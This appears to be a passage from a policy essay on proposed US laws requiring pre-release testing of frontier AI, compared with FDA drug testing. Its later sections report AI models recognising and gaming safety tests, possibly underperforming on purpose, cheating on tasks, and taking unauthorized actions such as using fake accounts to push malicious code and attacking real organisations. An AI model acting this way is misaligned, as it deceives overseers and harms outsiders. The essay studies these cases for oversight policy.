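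The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the draft would write CAISI into law, authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and have it license private testers, known as independent verification organizations. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

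Seven weeks after that draft appeared, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the draft did. The June draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the July bill does. A model that helped with many small attacks might therefore never meet the bill's definition.

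The July bill has the most detailed escalation of any of the proposals. For the largest developers, it works as follows:

1. A licensed verifier assesses the developer's safeguards and recommends corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer reports to the new under secretary of commerce for AI security and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.
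4. The under secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of it.
5. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
6. The secretary can suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company.

The suspension can start with a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

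This sequence resembles responsive regulation in that the government's response escalates, but the largest developers must accept assessments from the start instead of first receiving a request they may decline. Sexton objects that neither the bill nor the June draft requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether the government should block it. Developers must explain how they decide whether to release a model, but the decision remains theirs unless the secretary intervenes.

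In November, Trahan released a revised version that sets a federal minimum states can exceed, whereas the July bill would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, auditing or incident reporting. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more capable successor on its own. Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision. The revision still sets no binding federal safety standards, and it may have changed some of the July deadlines.

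#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities.

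Its three sponsors, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Jacobs describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

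The SAFE AI Act would give the secretary the emergency power almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. That is slightly longer than the longest path to a pediatric order under the 2003 law.

#### Two other Senate proposals

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would also require testing from the start. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation program and would bar the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the penalty would be $1 million a day, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

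*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, so by itself it might not require any particular test. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said a deal was a long way off on a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which appears to be the same effort.

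| Proposal | Must developers test before release? | Who tests | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Yes, by joining a federal program | Energy Department program | Release is illegal without taking part |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No separate approval | Private verifiers | An attorney general asks a court |
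| Senate duty-of-care draft, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Washington can block it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Ongoing assessment, but no approval | Private verifiers | The Commerce Department blocks it |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Yes | Private verifiers | The regulator withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Yes | Government evaluators | The commerce secretary blocks it |

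The proposals with known testing rules resemble PREA's treatment of new drugs more than its treatment of drugs already on sale. CAISI's agreements and the June executive order separately provide a voluntary stage. If Congress passed one of the bills, AI testing would have moved from a voluntary program to a requirement, as pediatric testing did, but without a large reward in between.

### Public or private testers

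The choice of tester affects how quickly any of these systems could start. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, argues that the government must do the checking at first because no private market for it exists yet. Private testers could take over gradually if a healthy market developed.

Khan reaches a similar view based on the number of companies. Private assessors, such as those used for government cloud services, are useful when there are too many products for officials to examine. With roughly five frontier developers, direct government testing might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent.

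The Washington Examiner piece draws the opposite conclusion and favors private verifiers because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. That is a good reason to pay several groups to develop tests, but a weaker one for letting private companies decide which models pass, especially when developers pay their own verifiers.

The July FRONTIER Act is meant to limit that conflict. A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, but not if it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to report the problems they find. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so disciplining them would fall mostly to the regulator.

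Sexton is open to testing by either CAISI or private verifiers. He notes that CAISI could get classified information more easily, while private verifiers might be better protected from White House pressure. The FRONTIER Act would limit that protection, because the commerce secretary would still decide whether to stop a model.

### Mandatory vetting and political retaliation

Sexton argues for mandatory vetting mainly because developers can leave a voluntary program whenever they like. He notes that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and he wants to keep AI models that fail review off the market. Reviews would continue after release, and decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

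Sexton also argues that the voluntary system is already political. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's, but the government treated the two models very differently. He asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War. The comparison makes this suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because officials had received a specific warning about Fable 5, and nobody has reported a similar one about GPT-5.5.

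The Cato Institute fears that a formal power to approve models would have the same problem. Officials could punish companies they disliked by demanding extra reviews, and they would be especially tempted to do so with AI because it produces speech. Companies might also capture the regulator and use it against competitors.

This is a serious objection to giving officials broad discretion, but Cato's own comparison weakens the case against a legal requirement. Cato accepts that FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and that FDA's procedures offer due process and oversight by Congress. The White House's informal approach to AI offers little of this. A company would have a better chance of resisting retaliation if officials had to publish their reasons and defend them in court.

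A requirement that applies to every model above a threshold also leaves less room for favoritism than a system that starts with requests. Under the five steps above, someone has to choose which developers get a request and which refusals lead to an order. Published triggers would narrow that choice but not remove it. The risk of retaliation is therefore a stronger argument against copying the procedure for drugs already on sale than against requiring tests of all new models.

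The July FRONTIER Act has several protections against misuse of its emergency power. The secretary must put the basis for an order in writing and state what the developer has to do to get it lifted. At a hearing, the secretary has the burden of justifying the order, and the developer can then go to federal court. Congress receives a copy of each order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

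These protections have weak points. The secretary can act without a technical assessment if the department has not already published relevant methods. The secretary must consult the under secretary, who cannot veto an order and owes the job to the secretary. Officials might also avoid the exclusive procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as espionage.

An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and even a mistaken one could be expensive. A 45-day suspension would cost the hypothetical developer about $75 million in profit, and a full 90-day order after that would bring the total to $225 million. A developer therefore needs a quick hearing, and an order should restrict only the dangerous use where possible. The July bill allows such limits, for example on particular users or ways of getting access.

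But protections for developers can also make it too hard for the government to act. Khan notes that in June, Anthropic proposed a testing system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By October, the company was circulating a draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

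### When the evaluator runs out of time

A deadline protects developers from a regulator that delays a release by never finishing its review. OpenAI's June framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

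Khan objects that the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. That could happen without any developer acting in bad faith, since several companies might release important models in the same month. OpenAI's proposal would still make developers disclose CAISI's findings and leave them liable for severe harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

The number of evaluations in progress equals the rate at which new models arrive multiplied by the time each evaluation takes. If five developers all matched Google's autumn pace and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would have about 12 under way at once:

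5 × (4 ÷ 49) × 30 ≈ 12

CAISI's current budget of $15 million would provide about $1.2 million a year for each of those 12 places, and the $100 million that Sexton recommends would provide about $8 million. If only a quarter of the models needed a full evaluation, CAISI would have about three evaluations under way, and its current budget would provide almost $5 million for each. A clear rule for skipping minor updates might therefore help as much as a large increase in funding.

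Money alone would not solve the problem quickly. Khan writes that running tests is fairly cheap compared with training a model, but that CAISI has to compete with AI companies for the few people who know how to design the tests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill establishes its regulator in a single line of the definitions section. The regulator would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, verifiers and which modifications require a new assessment.

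Khan suggests a time-limited extension, instead of automatic permission, when CAISI misses a deadline. FDA's practice is stricter, since a new drug stays off the market if the agency misses its target date for a decision. Applying that practice to AI would be hard to defend if the government provided too few testers, because a developer could lose months of sales through no fault of its own.

A 15-day extension would cost the hypothetical developer about $25 million, more than CAISI's annual budget. Developers might therefore prefer to pay fees that let CAISI hire more testers, as drug companies do when they apply to FDA. The fees should not let developers choose the testers or influence the results. If CAISI had not finished by the end of the extension, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers, like the trusted partners in the June executive order, while testing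 continued.

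## Differences between testing a medicine and testing an AI model

People who call for "an FDA for AI" seldom explain what makes FDA's system work, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) does so in detail. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator decides from the results whether to allow that step. Congress added PREA's pediatric study requirement to a system like this, so whatever makes approval regulation hard to apply to AI also weakens the pediatric precedent.

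In approval regulation, testing and the approval decision strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results to make its decision. Companies also have reason to behave well because the same regulator will soon judge their next product.

### What FDA can take for granted

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that help FDA do its job and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

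| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product is easy to define | It is usually a molecule | Other people can retrain a model or build it into new software, which changes its risks |
| The regulator knows the companies | A sponsor prepares each application | The leading developers are well known, but many other companies adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests measure known harms | Researchers have studied dangers such as liver damage for decades | Many harms have no agreed measure or probability |
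| The regulator can see that testing happens | Companies must register a drug with FDA before studying it in people | Developers document and disclose their tests inconsistently |
| Secret development is difficult | Insurers and pharmacies expect recognized products | Small labs could escape notice, though the largest training runs need data centers that a government could monitor |

The lack of established measures for catastrophic risk is perhaps the biggest obstacle, in their view. FDA reviewers know what liver damage looks like and how to estimate its frequency. With AI, people may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, or may not have thought of it at all. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had this weakness because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

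AI risks can also spread in ways that drug risks usually do not. A drug that fails in trials is not sold, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can run the model anywhere. If strict rules drive development to another country, AI developed there may still harm the country that wrote the rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters much more for AI than for medicines.

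They conclude only that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, not that it is impossible. The FDA's powers developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove a drug from the market but not stop it from entering. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962, after advances in statistics and clinical trials. Lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, could similarly help regulators learn how to define a model and which tests are informative. Differences between countries do not always weaken standards. Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States but gradually tightened them.

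This history is a reason to start with modest requirements, but Carpenter and Ezell also see a danger in doing so. US law did not require proof that drugs were effective until 1962, 56 years after the 1906 act, and a catastrophe could happen while AI regulators were still learning.

### Showing that a danger is absent

Researchers know how to frame the question a pediatric drug study should answer, and FDA can set out that question in detail in a written request. Bommasani and colleagues contrast medicine, where policymakers can often rely on randomized trials, with AI, which has no rigorous science of evaluation yet.

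It is much easier for an AI evaluation to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but one that fails may only have needed better instructions, tools or training. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

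Evaluators often cannot test for the harm directly either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, so they may instead give the model a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

A test that finds no harm is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a medicine. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. When none of 300 children in a study has a certain reaction, the rate among similar children is therefore probably below 1 percent. Running a model 300 times without a dangerous answer gives the same limit, but only for the prompts and tools in the test. Someone who wants to misuse the model will keep looking for a method that the testers missed.

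A test that finds no dangerous ability in an AI model proves little, which is an argument against making a release legal whenever the model passes. It is a much weaker argument against requiring the test, since finding a dangerous ability is useful and PREA requires sponsors to submit data whatever the results.

A wide margin of safety can also make a negative result more convincing. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Because new tools can make an old model more capable, the developer has to show that the model falls well short of the dangerous level. But that margin will be smallest for frontier models, the ones a testing law would cover.

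Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Testers can have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The advantage also helps less with a model that acts on its own, because it might perform badly on tests on purpose or use an ability that no human knew to look for.

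### Whether tests predict real use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Some of the gap comes from the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. A test of a model that only answers questions may therefore be a poor guide to how safe the same model is when it works as an agent.

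AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, a problem with no equivalent in drug trials. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to near US levels within a few months.

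It is less clear how much a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models that behaved well only under observation would be expected to do better in them. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. A wrong description moved performance in the opposite direction from a correct one.

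A smaller experiment found that simply telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs with the line and 34 percent without it, while the previous version's rate barely changed. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one artificial task.

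Developers have not settled how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. In Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction. Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about why some newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives better training and awareness of being tested as the possible explanations.

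Bad behavior in a test is easier to interpret than good behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines why the model tried to attack real people during a UK AISI test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that the setting is simulated.

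Uncertainty about whether tests are valid is a good reason to delay writing a passing score into law, but not to delay requiring developers to give testers access. Testers need data from real use to find out which tests predict how models behave in it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers simulate real use, forecast how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what users later encounter. The method works least well when models use tools, as agents do for much of their work. The FDA makes a similar inference when it uses adult trials to judge a drug's effectiveness in children, but it first needs evidence that the two groups are alike.

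Outside reviewers can check the tests as well as the models. OpenAI agreed to a six-week review of how well its alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Harm to outsiders and harm before release

A drug's side effects fall mainly on the patient who takes it, though overuse of antibiotics, for example, breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. With frontier AI, harm to outsiders is a central concern. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, and the attack did not depend on Hugging Face using the agent. A parent can ask about a drug's risks and refuse it, while a company has no such choice about being attacked by someone else's model.

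Customers therefore put less pressure on developers to test for these dangers, which is a reason to require tests earlier than Congress did for medicines. Liability could replace some of the missing pressure, but it would work badly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

An AI model can also cause harm before it is released. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that a misaligned model in internal use might try to corrupt its successor.

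Some powerful models may never be released to the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an unreleased model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A law that required testing only before public release would not cover such a model.

PREA is a poor guide here because it takes effect when a company applies to sell a drug. A closer precedent is the requirement to register an experimental drug with FDA before giving it to people. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should similarly need regulators' approval for large training runs, certain later modifications or the operation of big data centers. A narrower rule could require an outside evaluation before a developer gives a new model broad access to the developer's internal systems.

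Developers could object that they test many versions they will never sell, and that checking each would slow research. That is a reason to exempt small experiments, but outsiders can examine at least some internal work. UK AISI has tested unreleased Claude models in simulations of research inside an AI company. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let a team of six work inside the company for four months and examine its models during training, evaluation and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

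Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI accepted these evaluators voluntarily, but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. The pilots show that early outside testing is practical, and the gap between the pledge and the agreements shows why a government might want to require such testing.

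### Updates, tools and open weights

A drug stays the same even when doctors find new uses for it, whereas AI models change quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the model's launch. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. Anyone relying on the first version's results would already have underestimated the model.

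Developers update AI models often, which is a reason to require testing more than once. PREA does this in a simple way, since a new use or dosage form triggers a new duty to study the drug. An AI law could require new tests when a model becomes much more capable, gains access to powerful new tools or loses a safeguard, although the bills before Congress show how hard it is to define such changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but cannot be the main form of control. It recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring their use and renewing their authorization regularly.

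Companies other than the developer often change the model, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to their own software. Carpenter and Ezell warn that these companies tend to know less about the model than its developer and have fewer resources to test it. Requiring a full evaluation from each of them would be impractical.

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues suggest a system for reporting harmful events, like those for medicines. At first, reporting would be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary for lesser ones. Such reports could reveal dangers nobody thought to test for, but often only after someone had been hurt, so they would complement early testing without replacing it.

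Early testing is even more important for models with open weights. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. A late study of a dangerous drug can still lead FDA to take it off the market, but a late evaluation of an open model could only be used to warn people and help them prepare. If a government wants the power to prevent such a release, the model has to be evaluated before its weights are published.

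A US law might not stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. This limits what domestic testing can achieve and supports Carpenter and Ezell's case for international agreement. Testing would still help, because even a few months' warning would give hospitals, banks and other likely targets time to improve their defenses.

### A testing duty without control of the market

When Congress passed PREA, it added pediatric studies to the drug applications that companies already had to file. For AI, Congress would have to create the application, the agency to review it and the testing requirement.

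This is a strong practical reason to phase in mandatory testing, especially while CAISI is so small. Congress could start by requiring developers to test their models and report the results, without making them wait for approval. The European Union has taken roughly this approach.

The drawback is that an AI regulator would start with as little leverage as FDA has after approving a drug. Late studies are a problem well beyond pediatrics. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. A testing duty without control over release would therefore need much heavier penalties than FDA had.

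If Congress gave a regulator control over the release of AI models, that control might work even better than it does for drugs, because a frontier developer nearly always has another model on the way and would not want to begin the next review with a record of missed tests.

### Where AI is easier to test

AI testing is much faster than pediatric drug studies under BPCA, which GAO found took six years on average. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier AI systems in two years. Some evaluations take longer, particularly those that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, but few should need years.

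An AI evaluation is also cheaper to repeat than a pediatric drug trial. Testers can run many copies of a model on the same task and change one condition at a time, whereas a pediatric researcher has to recruit more children. Repetition helps reveal behavior that appears only occasionally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's July 2026 test of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, testers would have had a 79 percent chance of missing the problem with a single run, and only about a 10 percent chance with ten independent runs.

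AI evaluations do not need child participants, so one of the main reasons for deferring pediatric studies until after approval does not apply to them. Their speed and repeatability are further reasons to require them earlier than pediatric studies.

AI evaluations can endanger people who never agreed to take part. In a July test, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic has also found a fourth case like the three break-ins it disclosed in the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a setup error had connected the supposedly closed tests to the internet, and that the company's first search missed the fourth case, which happened in January and was not found until August.

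Better security can reduce this risk, though it delays testing somewhat. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each test. A law that requires testing should also require similar precautions and make testers report any harm to outsiders.
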